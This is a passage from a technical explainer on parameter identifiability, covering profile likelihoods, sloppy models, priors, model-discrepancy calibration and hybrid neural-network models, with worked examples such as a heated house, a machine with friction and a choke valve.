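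The matrix describes the model only near one setting of the parameters. Preston and colleagues give the example of a reading equal to 1 + 1/θ. Raising θ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the reading from 3 to 2, which is easy to detect, but raising θ from 100 to 200 lowers the reading only from 1.01 to 1.005. The engineer doesn't know the true value in advance and so has to repeat the calculation at several plausible values.

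### The profile likelihood

Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, proposed a check that does not depend on a local approximation. It uses the ordinary measure of misfit, χ², which is the sum of the squared differences between measured and predicted values, each divided by its measurement error. The profile likelihood of a parameter θᵢ is the lowest misfit that the model can reach for each value of θᵢ:

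PL(θᵢ) = min χ²(θ), taken over all the other parameters

The engineer calculates it as follows.

1. Fit all the parameters and note the lowest χ².
2. Fix θᵢ at a slightly different value and fit all the others again.
3. Record the new χ², then move θᵢ further, in both directions.
4. Keep every value of θᵢ for which χ² is at most 3.84 above the lowest. These values form the 95 percent confidence interval.

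Fitting the other parameters again in step 2 is essential, because it gives them every chance to make up for the change in θᵢ.

If the data determine a parameter, its profile is bowl-shaped and crosses the 3.84 threshold on both sides. A completely flat profile means that the other parameters can compensate for any value of that parameter. The profile of R in the house is completely flat when η is unknown, and more readings of the same kind won't change that.

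A one-sided profile has a lowest point and crosses the threshold in one direction, but levels off below the threshold in the other. R has such a profile when η is known and the technician reads the thermometer only after one and two hours. If both readings are exactly right, the data rule out values of R below about 0.4 K/kW, because such a leaky house would have stopped warming too early. The data set no upper limit, because a house that lost no heat at all would also fit. A reading after 60 hours would provide an upper limit.

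Raue and colleagues applied the method to a model of a signalling pathway in which a hormone activates a protein called STAT. The activated molecules form pairs, enter the cell nucleus and later return. The measurements covered activated STAT and total STAT outside the nucleus, both in arbitrary units. Four of the seven parameters had flat profiles: the pairing rate, the initial concentration and two conversion factors for the measurements. Raue and colleagues varied one of these four and recorded how the other three changed, which showed that the four shared a single scale that the data did not determine.

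The rate at which STAT enters the nucleus had a one-sided profile, with a lower limit of about 0.07 and no upper limit. Fisher information gives almost the same lower limit but also an upper limit of about 1.4, which makes the rate look well measured. It gives an upper limit because it fits a parabola to the bottom of the profile, and a parabola always crosses the threshold on both sides. Wieland and colleagues show further cases in which the parabola gives an interval that is too wide, or so wide that a one-sided profile is mistaken for a flat one.

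The profiles can also help researchers choose the next experiment. Raue and colleagues plotted the unmeasured states for the different settings along each profile and looked for when the curves differed most. They then simulated two more measurements, the initial concentration and the share of activated STAT that was in pairs after 20 minutes. These measurements set an upper limit on the nuclear entry rate and resolved the common scale. The pairing rate was no longer structurally ambiguous, but the data still didn't confine it to a finite interval.

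Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, propose measuring the width of a positive parameter's finite interval by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of its upper limit to its lower limit. A score of 1 means that the limits differ by a factor of ten. In their tests on epidemic models, scores stayed higher for parameters of processes that nobody observes directly, and measuring more quantities considerably lowered the scores for disease progression and recovery. They warn that a narrow interval does not necessarily contain the true value as often as it should.

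### Sensitivities that differ a millionfold

Poorly determined parameters are normal in large models. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 published models of biological clocks, metabolism, cell signalling and similar systems. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. For each model, they calculated the Fisher information matrix for complete recordings of every type of molecule. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. Uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so in those models the worst-determined combination of parameters was more than a thousand times as uncertain as the best. The eigenvalues were also spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there was no clear cutoff between important and unimportant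 combinations. They call such models "sloppy".

They then calculated how precisely very good data would determine the parameters. They assumed that the equations were exactly right and that the experimenter had 100 readings per parameter, each with an error of 10 percent. In most of the models, many parameters still had 95 percent intervals whose upper limit was more than twice the lower.

One of the 17 was a 48-parameter model of growth-factor signalling, which an earlier team had fitted to 68 data points. Every parameter had an interval spanning more than a factor of 50, a score of at least 1.7 on Karami's scale. Yet the model made precise predictions of how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. To make one of these predictions by measuring parameters one at a time, an experimenter would have had to measure 24 of them to within 25 percent, and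 a thousandfold uncertainty in just one would have made the prediction useless. Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should concentrate on predictions rather than parameters.

Other researchers disputed how general this difficulty is. Hagen, White and Tidor (2013), in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, found that a few simulated experiments, chosen to complement one another, could constrain the parameters of a model of growth-factor signalling. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) reports that sloppiness also depends on the choice of experiments and on the noise, and that it is not the same as a lack of identifiability. The parameters can be identified if the smallest eigenvalue is large enough for the purpose, even if another is a million times larger.

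White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) replied in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that complementary experiments can make details the modeller left out important, so that the model no longer fits. This problem comes from wrong equations rather than scarce data, but it means that simulations with a perfect model overstate what experimental design can do.

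The most recent reply is the most relevant to physical names. In *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026), Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues accept that sloppy models can predict well, but point out that the same insensitivity to parameter values makes a good fit very weak evidence for those values. They compared two models of the cell division cycle in frog embryos. The detailed model has 13 free parameters, while the simple one has three because it replaces part of the network with a response curve measured in experiments. They varied the rates at which the cell makes and breaks down a key protein, and checked which pairs of rates could give the right cycle time. About 85 percent of the pairs could do so in the detailed model, with suitable values for the other 11 parameters, compared with about 2 percent in the simple one.

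One could object that the simple model used an extra measurement. Gelens and colleagues answer that fitting the detailed model to the same curve would not determine its 11 internal parameters, since many combinations of them produce that curve. This is convincing for the internal parameters but less so for the two rates being compared, because fitting the curve would presumably narrow the range of those rates considerably. Either way, the cycle time alone gives a biologist no reason to trust the detailed model's rates.

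### Fitting a valve whose properties are known

A good way to test the whole procedure is to simulate data from known parameter values and then try to recover those values from the data. Hotvedt and colleagues did this with their model of a petroleum well's choke valve. They took realistic combinations of pressures, temperatures and valve openings from two oil fields and used the purely mechanistic model to calculate the oil flow for each, without adding noise. Then they fitted both the mechanistic model and the hybrid model, in which a neural network replaces the formula for the flow area, to the simulated data.

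They fitted each model once with almost no regularisation and once with a penalty based on a prior mean and standard deviation for each physical parameter. The penalty for moving a parameter away from its prior mean is larger when the prior is narrower. Densities are in kilograms per cubic metre and the molar mass is in kilograms per mole.

| | True value | Prior | Mechanistic, no penalty | Hybrid, no penalty | Mechanistic, penalty | Hybrid, penalty |
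|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil density | 760 | 800 ± 33 | 979 | 737 | 777 | 772 |
| Water density | 1,010 | 1,025 ± 8 | 1,302 | 976 | 1,027 | 1,025 |
| Molar mass of gas | 0.021 | 0.027 ± 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Gas expansion coefficient | 1.30 | 1.32 ± 0.03 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Critical pressure ratio | 0.55 | 0.60 ± 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Discharge coefficient | 1.0 | 0.9 ± 0.25 | 0.88 | – | 0.99 | – |

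Without the penalty, the mechanistic model predicted the flow with zero error but gave an oil density of 979, which is 29 percent too high. An engineer would probably reject 1,302 as a density for water, but 979 is believable for a heavy crude oil, so someone who checked only whether the oil density was plausible would have accepted the wrong value.

Hotvedt and colleagues found by experiment that fixing the discharge coefficient at its true value recovered the true values of the other parameters. This is because the discharge coefficient multiplies the flow, and the rest of the formula grows with the square root of the densities. If every density rises by a factor s and the discharge coefficient falls by a factor √s, the predicted flow stays the same. An engineer could have found this ambiguity from the equation before fitting anything. The fitted values fit this pattern, since the oil and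 water densities are both 1.29 times the true ones and the discharge coefficient is 0.88, which is 1/√1.29.

The hybrid model has the same ambiguity, because its network has absorbed the discharge coefficient and can rescale the flow area instead. Its densities were closer to the true values, but the data still did not determine them.

### Where the penalised values come from

With the penalty, all the values look reasonable, so Hotvedt and colleagues regard the models as still physically interpretable. Among all the settings that fit the flow perfectly, the penalty is smallest where every density is about 1.7 percent too high. There, the water density is 1,027 and the discharge coefficient is 0.99, the values the mechanistic fit returned. The prior for water density is much narrower in relative terms than the others, so it largely determined the scale.

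The data moved the molar mass of gas from a prior mean of 0.027 to 0.022, close to the true 0.021, and moved the critical pressure ratio to the correct value. They also determine the ratio of oil density to water density. The fitted oil density is roughly this ratio multiplied by a water density that came mostly from the prior. It is too high because the prior mean for water density was too high.

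More data would not have corrected this. A prior normally loses influence as data accumulate, but here the data were already free of noise. When several solutions fit the data equally well, even a weak prior determines which one is chosen.

Hotvedt and colleagues then fitted both models to historical records from six wells on the Edvard Grieg field off Norway and tested them on the three most recent months. The hybrid model cut the median prediction error from 14.0 to 9.1 percent. For both models, the fitted water density in every well was 1,025, which equals the prior mean to four digits.

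This might be the true density in all six wells, but the fits are not evidence that it is. If the records had contained much information about water density, their noise would have pushed the estimates slightly up in some wells and down in others. The simplest explanation is that the predicted flow hardly depends on water density, as expected in a well that produces little water, and that the penalty kept the parameter at its starting value.

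Regularisation therefore preserves only the weakest of the three claims, that the value is plausible. The water density is plausible only because the modeller chose a plausible value and the fit returned it. The value is unique only in the formal sense that the penalised fit has a single best answer, and a modeller with a different prior would get a different answer from the same records. Preston and colleagues likewise write that priors and regularisation help the fitting algorithm without improving identifiability as such.

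Whether the value is true depends on where the prior came from. If a laboratory had analysed water from each well and found a density of 1,025, that result would justify the name "water density" and could also fix the scale of the oil density. If 1,025 is only a typical figure for salty water, the fitted value is a typical figure too, and nobody should report it as a property of the well.

The penalty didn't always keep the learned values plausible either. In one well, the mechanistic model gave an oil density of 608, almost six prior standard deviations below the prior mean. The network's flow area increased as the valve opened in some wells, as it should, but went to zero in others, which Hotvedt and colleagues found lacked measurements for part of the valve's range.

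### Compare before and after

A modeller who uses priors can find out what the data added by comparing each estimate, and its spread, before and after the fit. For a single parameter in a linear model with normally distributed errors, the estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − w) · (value from the data alone) + w · (prior mean)

w = (spread after / spread before)²

Suppose the prior for the oil density has a standard deviation of 33. If the fit reduces it to 30, w is 0.83, and most of the estimate comes from the prior. If the fit reduces it to 10, w is 0.09, and nearly all of the estimate comes from the data. The formula is only approximate for other models, but a standard deviation that has hardly shrunk is always a warning that the data may not determine the variable.

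The spread is necessary because an estimate can stay unchanged whether or not the data are informative. If the water density stays at 1,025 and its standard deviation falls from 8 to 1, the data have confirmed the prior, but if the standard deviation stays at 8, they have added nothing. The penalised fit in the choke-valve study returns only one best value per parameter, so the modeller would have to calculate the spread separately, for instance by sampling parameter settings in proportion to their probability.

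An estimate that moves by many prior standard deviations, like the oil density of 608, is also suspect, because either the prior was wrong or the parameter is compensating for an error elsewhere in the model.

The comparison can mislead when parameters depend on one another. In the simulated valve, the spread of the oil density would shrink a great deal, but much of the reduction would come from the narrow prior for water rather than from the data. To detect this, the modeller can shift one prior at a time and refit. If the prior mean for water went up by 20, the best estimate would rise by about 19 for water and about 14 for oil, and the predicted flow would stay exactly the same. The modeller can also drop the penalty and plot the profile likelihood of each density, which would be flat in every case.

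## Allow for errors in the equations

A parameter can pass both earlier checks and still have the wrong value, because both checks assume that the equations are correct. The data can determine at most the value that makes the equations fit best. If the equations leave something out, as the free-fall formula left out air resistance for the plastic ball, the best-fitting value shifts to offset the omission as much as possible. Its error depends on the model discrepancy, which is the difference between reality and the model's prediction when the physical parameters have their true values.

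### A machine with friction

The statisticians Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied this problem in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014), using an example simple enough to solve by hand. Someone puts an effort x into a machine and measures the work y that comes out. The model is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, the rate at which it turns effort into work. In reality, friction takes a larger share as the effort grows, and the work is

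0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At very small efforts the losses vanish and the machine delivers 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, so the true β is 0.65. Under the model's equation, β is identifiable because a single noise-free measurement at any effort above zero would determine it.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014) reports the estimates that ordinary linear regression gives for simulated measurements spread evenly over three ranges of effort. The standard deviations are in brackets.

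| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data make the engineer more certain of a wrong value. On the highest range, the true efficiency is about 5 standard deviations from the estimate after 11 measurements and about 17 after 91. On the lowest range, 31 measurements happened to give 0.656, which is almost right, but more measurements would move the estimate towards 0.605.

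These limits arise because regression estimates the slope of a line through the origin as a weighted average of the measured ratios y/x, with weights x². The real ratio is 0.62 at an effort of 1, 0.54 at 4 and 0.50 at 6. All of these ratios are below 0.65, and the regression gives the most weight to the largest efforts, where friction is worst.

An engineer who relied only on Fisher information would choose the worst range. Large efforts produce large outputs, so 91 measurements at efforts between 2 and 6 determine β three times as precisely as 91 between 0.1 and 2, but the resulting estimate is more than three times as far from the true value.

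### A correction term that fits any value

The standard remedy comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*. Calibration here means estimating a model's parameters from measurements of the real system. They added the discrepancy to the equation as an unknown curve:

observation = model + discrepancy + noise

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

They modelled δ as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. The modeller chooses how large and how smooth the curves tend to be, then estimates θ and δ together.

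However, θ and δ are not jointly identifiable. Whatever value the modeller picks for θ, subtracting the model from reality leaves a curve δ that makes the fit perfect. For the machine, three such pairs look like this:

| | Effort 1 | Effort 2 | Effort 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real work | 0.619 | 1.182 | 2.167 |
| Discrepancy if β = 0.65 | −0.031 | −0.118 | −0.433 |
| Discrepancy if β = 0.55 | +0.069 | +0.082 | −0.033 |
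| Discrepancy if β = 0.50 | +0.119 | +0.182 | +0.167 |

Unlimited data would determine the first row exactly but would not help anyone choose among the other three. More generally, Tuo and Wu (2015) point out in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* that the pair of parameter and discrepancy is not unique even when both reality and the model are completely known.

The estimate of β therefore depends on the prior. A Gaussian process centred on zero favours small discrepancies, but the true discrepancy is negative at every effort and grows in size as effort increases. The prior therefore favours values of β near 0.55 over the true value, 0.65. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, list average estimates of 0.535 from 31 measurements at efforts between 0.2 and 4, and 0.533 from 61. The best-fitting value without a correction term is 0.566, so the correction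 made the estimate slightly worse. It did make the uncertainty more realistic. O'Hagan found that the distribution of β became much broader and no longer narrowed around a wrong value as data accumulated, although it still missed the true value.

The method does improve predictions within the range of the data. O'Hagan's predictions got better with more measurements at an effort of 1.5, but not at 6, because all the measurements were taken at efforts below 4 and contained no information about the discrepancy beyond that. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, write that many still consider the method a gold standard for such interpolation, but that it has serious drawbacks when the goal is to estimate the parameters. The prior on the discrepancy can still affect the parameter estimates no matter how many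 measurements the modeller collects.

A simulated test supports the view that the trouble comes from separating the two terms. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) gave the fitting program the true discrepancy, which is known only in a simulation, and let it estimate the rest. The program then recovered the calibration parameters stably in all three configurations tested.

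### Knowing where the equation holds

Partial knowledge of the discrepancy can be enough. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan assumed that the machine's discrepancy and its slope are both zero at x = 0, and that the slope is negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. Under these constraints, the average estimate rose to 0.641 with 31 measurements and to 0.638 with 61.

The condition on the slope at zero is mainly what anchors β to the machine's efficiency. The slope of the real curve is β plus the slope of the discrepancy, so if the discrepancy has zero slope at x = 0, β must equal the slope of the real curve there. That slope is what "efficiency" was supposed to mean, the work per unit of effort before friction losses. The constraint is justified because the engineer knows that friction hardly matters at low effort. If the machine had a sticky bearing that wasted most of a small effort, the constraint would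 be false and the estimate would be wrong again.

A softer version lets the discrepancy grow gradually. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, part of an online course for nuclear physicists, models the discrepancy as a Gaussian process whose typical size increases with x, so the fit treats the theory as more reliable at small x. The course applies this first to a dropped ball, where x is the time since release, and then to simulated collisions of heavy nuclei. In the collision test, described in Nuclear TALENT's *Example*, the fit without a discrepancy term matched the data more closely, but the fits with one came closer to what the imperfect model predicts at the true parameter values. An imperfect model with the true parameter values should miss the data by the amount of the discrepancy, so choosing the fit that matches the data more closely can select the worse parameters.

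Extra measurements can help too. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends calibrating to several outputs or operating conditions at once. For the machine, a sensor for frictional heat would show how much work is lost. A second output helps only if the parameter and the discrepancy affect it differently from the first, because otherwise the same trade-off between them fits both outputs.

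Li and Xiong try to get by with weaker knowledge. They split the total difference between reality and the model into two parts. One is the discrepancy that remains at the true parameter value, and the other is the error from using a wrong value, which they treat as proportional to how wrong it is. They prove that the parameter is identifiable once the modeller fixes c, the total of the first part over some range of conditions. For the machine with efforts from 0.2 to 4, their condition amounts to

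β = (4.583 − c) / 7.98

where 4.583 is the area under the real curve and 7.98 is the area under the line y = x. The default, c = 0, gives 0.574. Setting c to −0.6035 gives exactly 0.65, but Li and Xiong could calculate that number only because they already knew the true efficiency. With real data, an error in c passes straight into β.

They get a more useful result by applying the default only to low efforts. Assuming that the discrepancy adds up to zero between 0.2 and 1 gives a β of 0.628, and an engineer could justify that assumption without knowing β in advance. In a simulated falling-ball experiment with a true acceleration of 10, the ordinary best fit gave 7.41, and applying the default to the full one-second fall gave 7.76. Applying it only to the first half-second, before air resistance had built up, gave 8.94.

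So "identifiable" has a limited meaning here. Li and Xiong acknowledge that different constraints define the parameter differently, and that the defined value need not be the physical one. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) presents a newer version that adds a term for larger deviations from the true parameter value. This version was significantly better than existing calibration methods at predicting how mirrors for chip-making machines respond to temperatures far above those in the training data. That is encouraging, but the modeller must still supply the constants, which default to zero.

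### When the best fit becomes the definition

Tuo and Wu take a different way out. Since the data cannot determine the physical value, they redefine the "true" value as the one that brings the model closest to reality:

θ\* = the θ that minimises ∫ (reality − model)² dx

This value is normally unique, and Tuo and Wu give a method whose estimates converge to it. They also show that estimates from a simplified form of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method can converge to a different value. The new definition suits prediction well because θ\* gives the smallest average squared error over the chosen conditions.

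This definition changes what the name means, though. The same machine now has an "efficiency" of 0.566 for efforts between 0.2 and 4, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. The value would also change if the modeller measured closeness differently, as Tuo and Wu point out. One of their examples is spot welding, where a current melts two metal sheets together. The simulation takes the electrical resistance between the sheets as an input, but nobody can measure it in the experiment. Under the new definition, "contact resistance" is whatever number best predicts the size of the weld over the loads and currents tested. A laboratory that tested other currents could report a different resistance for the same metal, and neither number would be safe to use in somebody else's simulation.

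Other methods use much the same definition less explicitly. *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models* (Plumlee, 2017) requires the discrepancy to be orthogonal to the model's sensitivity to its parameters. For the machine, x·δ(x) must therefore sum to zero over the range, which is the condition that the least-squares value satisfies. The true discrepancy cannot satisfy this condition because it is negative everywhere.

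*Process Optimization Under Uncertainty for Improving the Bond Quality of Polymer* (2026), a study of 3D printing, describes a common practice in which engineers leave out the discrepancy during calibration and then fit a separate model to the remaining error. The second step can improve the predictions, but the parameters keep any bias from the first step.

Woody, Ghaffari and Hund (2019) are more explicit about this choice in *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors*. In their method, the modeller writes down a loss function, a formula for how bad each mismatch is, and the target is the parameter value with the lowest expected loss. They also observe that every calibration method needs some assumption about the form of the discrepancy. They consider it debatable whether a model input has a "true" value at all, and settle for the practical answer that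 it has one insofar as it helps to predict conditions that nobody has measured.

The physical value can still predict badly inside a crude model. At an effort of 6, the machine delivers 3.0 units of work. The model predicts 3.9 with the true efficiency and about 3.2 with the value fitted to efforts between 2 and 6. The true efficiency is useful when an engineer moves it to a better equation that includes friction, or compares the machine with another that loses less. An engineer who only wants to predict the output at high efforts should use the fitted value and call it "average work per unit of effort, 2 to 6".

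### Parameters with no exact counterpart

In the machine, at least, 0.65 is a definite property of the real curve. O'Hagan's second example has a parameter for which no such property exists. Someone puts an object into a hot medium that is itself cooling, so the object first warms up and then cools down. The model and reality are

model: θ₁·t·e^(−θ₂t)

reality: 10t / (1 + t²/10)^1.5

The parameter θ₁ is the initial heating rate, which corresponds to the real curve's slope of 10 at time zero. θ₂ is the cooling rate, but the real cooling is not exponential, so no single rate describes it. In the model, subtracting the temperature's relative rate of change from 1/t gives θ₂ at every moment. The same calculation on the real curve gives 3t/(10 + t²), which is 0.15 at time 0.5, rises to 0.47 around time 3.2 and falls to 0.32 by time 8.

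O'Hagan nevertheless needed a "true" value to compare the estimates with. He took it from the point of inflection, where the temperature falls fastest. The model's relative slope there is −θ₂/2 and the real one is −0.207, which gives θ₂ = 0.413. Other choices would be just as reasonable. Matching the time of the highest temperature gives 0.447, and matching the time of the inflection gives 0.516.

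He then fitted the model to 91 observations on each of three ranges of time, without a discrepancy term.

| | Time 0.1 to 1 | Time 0.2 to 2 | Time 0.4 to 4 | "True" value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial heating rate θ₁ | 10.57 (0.11) | 11.11 (0.13) | 12.77 (0.19) | 10 |
| Cooling rate θ₂ | 0.159 (0.049) | 0.237 (0.023) | 0.401 (0.033) | 0.413 |

The fit to the longest range gives a cooling rate of 0.401, which is well within one standard deviation of 0.413 but more than three from 0.516, so whether it succeeded depends on which definition O'Hagan happened to choose. The initial heating rate, unlike the cooling rate, has a definite true value, and the same fit misses it by more than 14 standard deviations. The fit to the shortest range comes closest to the initial heating rate but gives a highest temperature of 19.4, when the true value is 12.2.

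The modeller has to choose which feature of the real curve "cooling rate" means here, such as the relative slope at a stated time, and specify that feature in the name. Better data can't determine which feature to choose. Until the modeller does this, the discrepancy is also undefined, because it is what remains after subtracting the model's output at the true parameter values from the real curve. The *Discussion* in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a statistical software package, likewise describes the discrepancy as a useful way to represent a very complicated difference, with no true value of its own.

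### Refit on a different range

In both of O'Hagan's examples, the estimates change with the range of conditions. An engineer can therefore test the model without knowing the true value, by fitting it separately to data from two ranges and comparing the estimates. If the equations are right and the data determine the parameter, the two estimates should differ only by noise. With 91 measurements on each range, the machine's estimated efficiency is 0.611 at low efforts and 0.528 at high ones. The difference of 0.083 has a standard error of about 0.022, so it is far too large to be chance.

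Suppose the heated house has an electric radiator, so that R and C are identifiable, and that its true R is 5 K/kW, but the equation leaves out sunlight through the windows. In January it is on average 20 K colder outside than inside, so the house loses 4 kW. If the sun supplies 0.4 kW of this and the radiator the other 3.6, an engineer who attributes all the heat to the radiator gets an R of 20/3.6, or about 5.6 K/kW. In April the average difference is 10 K and the loss is 2 kW, of which the sun supplies half. The same calculation now gives an R of 10 K/kW, twice the true value, even though the insulation has not changed.

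The direction of the change often suggests what is missing from the equation. If R rises with the hours of sunshine, the missing factor is probably sunlight through the windows, and the engineer can add a term for measured sunlight or use only nights that follow overcast days. For the machine, the estimates rise as the efforts get smaller. With unlimited data, the estimate is 0.565 for efforts up to 4 and 0.605 for efforts up to 2. The average efforts in these ranges, weighted as the regression weights them, are about 3.0 and 1.5. A straight line through these two points reaches 0.645 at zero effort. That is close to the true value, but to extrapolate this way the engineer has to know that the equation becomes exact at zero effort.

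An estimate that stays the same across two ranges is weaker evidence than one that changes. With only 11 measurements on each range, the machine's efficiency came out at 0.549 and 0.533, which agree well within their errors although both are far too low. The two ranges must also differ in whatever the equation leaves out. Comparing one January with the next would not reveal that the equation omits sunlight, because both months get about the same amount.

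Some errors don't show up whatever range the data cover. If friction took a tenth of the work at every effort, the real curve would be 0.585x, a straight line. The model would fit it exactly and return 0.585 everywhere, and the engineer would have to measure the friction separately to find that the efficiency without it is 0.65.

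## Find out what a neural network inside the equations can absorb

An engineer who suspects that an equation leaves something out can add a neural network to it and train the network together with the physical parameters. Ideally, the network learns only the missing part, and the fitted values of R and C no longer compensate for it. But if the network also learns part of a term already in the equation, that term's parameter can have almost any value without affecting the fit.

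### A house with a learned term

Add a learned term g to the equation for the heated house, and write x for T − Ta, the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures:

dT/dt = −x/(RC) + ηu/C + g

Suppose that the heater is an electric radiator, so that η = 1, that C is 4 kWh/K, and that the network calculates g from x alone. The following two models then always give the same temperatures:

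R = 5 K/kW: dT/dt = −x/20 + u/4 + g(x)

R = 10 K/kW: dT/dt = −x/40 + u/4 + (g(x) − x/40)

The expression in brackets is also a function of x, so the network can learn it as easily as g(x). Every other positive R has a matching function too. The fitted R therefore depends on where training stopped, and the owner can't read it as the thermal resistance of the walls. The data do determine the sum −x/(RC) + g(x). Multiplying this sum by −C gives the net heat that the house loses at each temperature difference, and the engineer can report it as such. C keeps its meaning because no function of x can reproduce the response to the radiator.

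Now suppose the network's only input is the measured sunshine, s. Compare two hours with equal sunshine and the radiator off. In the first, the house is 10 K warmer than outdoors and cools by 0.25 K per hour. In the second, it is 20 K warmer and cools by 0.75 K per hour. The learned term is the same in both hours, so it cancels when the engineer subtracts one cooling rate from the other. The extra 10 K causes 0.5 K per hour of extra cooling, so RC is 20 hours and R is 5 K/kW. The learned term is also uniquely determined at that level of sunshine, where it is 0.25 K per hour, or 1 kW of heat.

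This works only if sunshine and x vary independently. If every sunny hour in the record is also mild, so that s determines x, then x/40 is a function of sunshine and the network can absorb it. The engineer can prevent this by heating the house to different temperatures on equally sunny days.

The riskiest inputs to give the network are the date and time. In a single record, x and u each have one value at every moment, so a network that takes the date and time can reproduce any part of the equation, and any values of R and C will fit. Data from a second, identical house next door, kept at a different temperature, would help because the same g(t) applies to both houses, and subtracting one equation from the other removes it.

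The table assumes perfect data, a known η and fuel power that varies independently of everything else.

| Inputs of the learned term | R | C |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature difference | no | yes |
| Temperature difference and fuel power | no | no |
| Sunshine, varying independently of the temperature difference | yes | yes |
| Date and time, one house | no | no |
| Date and time, two identical houses at different temperatures | yes | yes |

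Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy curve can likewise absorb effects that the parameters should explain. The engineer can check for this before training by listing the network's inputs and identifying which physical terms one could calculate from them.

### The same rule in other equations

Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, extend structural identifiability from parameters to unknown functions. A function is identifiable if no other function could produce the same perfect data. They first consider a single state X, whose rate of change is the sum of an unknown function f and a known formula m with unknown parameters p:

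Ẋ = f(X) + m(X, p)

Here f is never identifiable. If we replace p with any other values p\*, the function f\*(X) = f(X) + m(X, p) − m(X, p\*) leaves the sum of the two terms unchanged. The same happens in larger systems when the network takes every input of the physical term, and neither the network nor the term's parameters appear in any other equation. For example, if a network learns an unknown part of the restoring force on a mass oscillating on a spring, even perfect records of position and speed can't determine the spring's stiffness.

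When every state is measured and every equation contains such a network, the data determine only the whole right-hand side of each equation. Loman and colleagues point out that the hybrid model is then equivalent to a neural ODE and that the known formula contributes no knowledge. The data therefore don't determine a stiffness reported from such a model.

The ambiguity can disappear if the unknown function appears in two equations, as in this pair:

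Ẋ₁ = f(X₂) − d·X₁

Ẋ₂ = X₁ − f(X₂)

Here f is a flow that leaves one vessel and enters another. If the experimenter measures both states, the second equation gives f as X₁ − Ẋ₂, and the first then gives d. Measuring X₂ alone is also enough, except in special cases, such as when f is a straight line.

The choice of measurement can matter in ways that are hard to guess. Take two proteins that activate each other and decay at different rates:

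Ẋ₁ = f(X₂) − c·X₁

Ẋ₂ = X₁ − d·X₂

One might expect that the best way to learn f is to measure its input, X₂. But eliminating X₁ gives

Ẍ₂ = −(c + d)·Ẋ₂ + f(X₂) − cd·X₂

and f can absorb the last term. The rates c = 0.8 and d = 0.3 fit exactly as well as c = d = 0.55, if the slope of f rises by 0.0625. Measuring X₁ instead determines both rates and f, as long as f is curved and has no flat stretches. In simulations from eight starting conditions, the 25 best fits agreed on f when Loman and colleagues used measurements of X₁. With measurements of X₂, the fitted functions differed from the true one by roughly a straight line. Knowing the starting values of both proteins, or knowing that the two rates are equal, also removes the ambiguity.

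Knowledge about the shape of the function can be an anchor too. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (Loman and Baker, 2025) studies a protein that stimulates its own production, so that Ẋ = f(X) − d·X. The algebra is the same as for the house. If production, f(X), levels off at high X, only one value of d is possible, because any other value would add a straight line to f, which would then never level off. Knowing only that production never falls as X rises gives a lower limit on d. The anchor also needs data at high X, because if the measurements stop too early, a network with the wrong d can fit them and still level off beyond their range.

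### When the network stands for the sensor

A network can also represent the observation map, for example when an epidemiologist follows an outbreak through traces of virus in wastewater and doesn't know how the traces depend on the number of infected people. Loman and colleagues treat this problem in their paper on observation maps. Their simplest example is a substance that is produced at a constant rate p and decays at the rate d, while a sensor records Y = h(X):

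Ẋ = p − d·X

All we know about h is that it is smooth and either always rises or always falls.

| Production | Decay rate d | Observation map h |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Known rate | yes | yes |
| Unknown rate | yes | no, only up to the scale of X |

If none of the substance is being produced, the sensor's reading could fall at 0.1 per hour because the substance decays at that rate and the reading is proportional to the amount. The reading would fall just as fast if the substance decayed at 0.2 per hour and the sensor recorded the square root of the amount. We could rule out the square root if we knew that the sensor responds proportionally to very small amounts.

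With production, the amount X settles at p/d. Close to that level, any smooth sensor responds almost proportionally to small deviations, so its reading approaches its final value at rate d, whatever the map from amount to reading. If p is unknown, however, doubling p and X and stretching the map to match leaves every reading unchanged. The modeller can then call d the "decay rate" but has to call X the "relative amount" rather than the "amount".

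In the paper's other examples, the data also determine some rates but leave some scales undetermined. In an epidemic with a learned wastewater map, perfect data determine the recovery rate, but they determine the transmission rate and the map only if the modeller knows the population size. In a chain of two radioactive decays watched by a faulty detector, the data determine both decay rates, and one calibration sample with a known amount determines the map. For predators and prey, no number of uncalibrated predator sensors can determine how many predators there are, even if somebody counts the prey directly.

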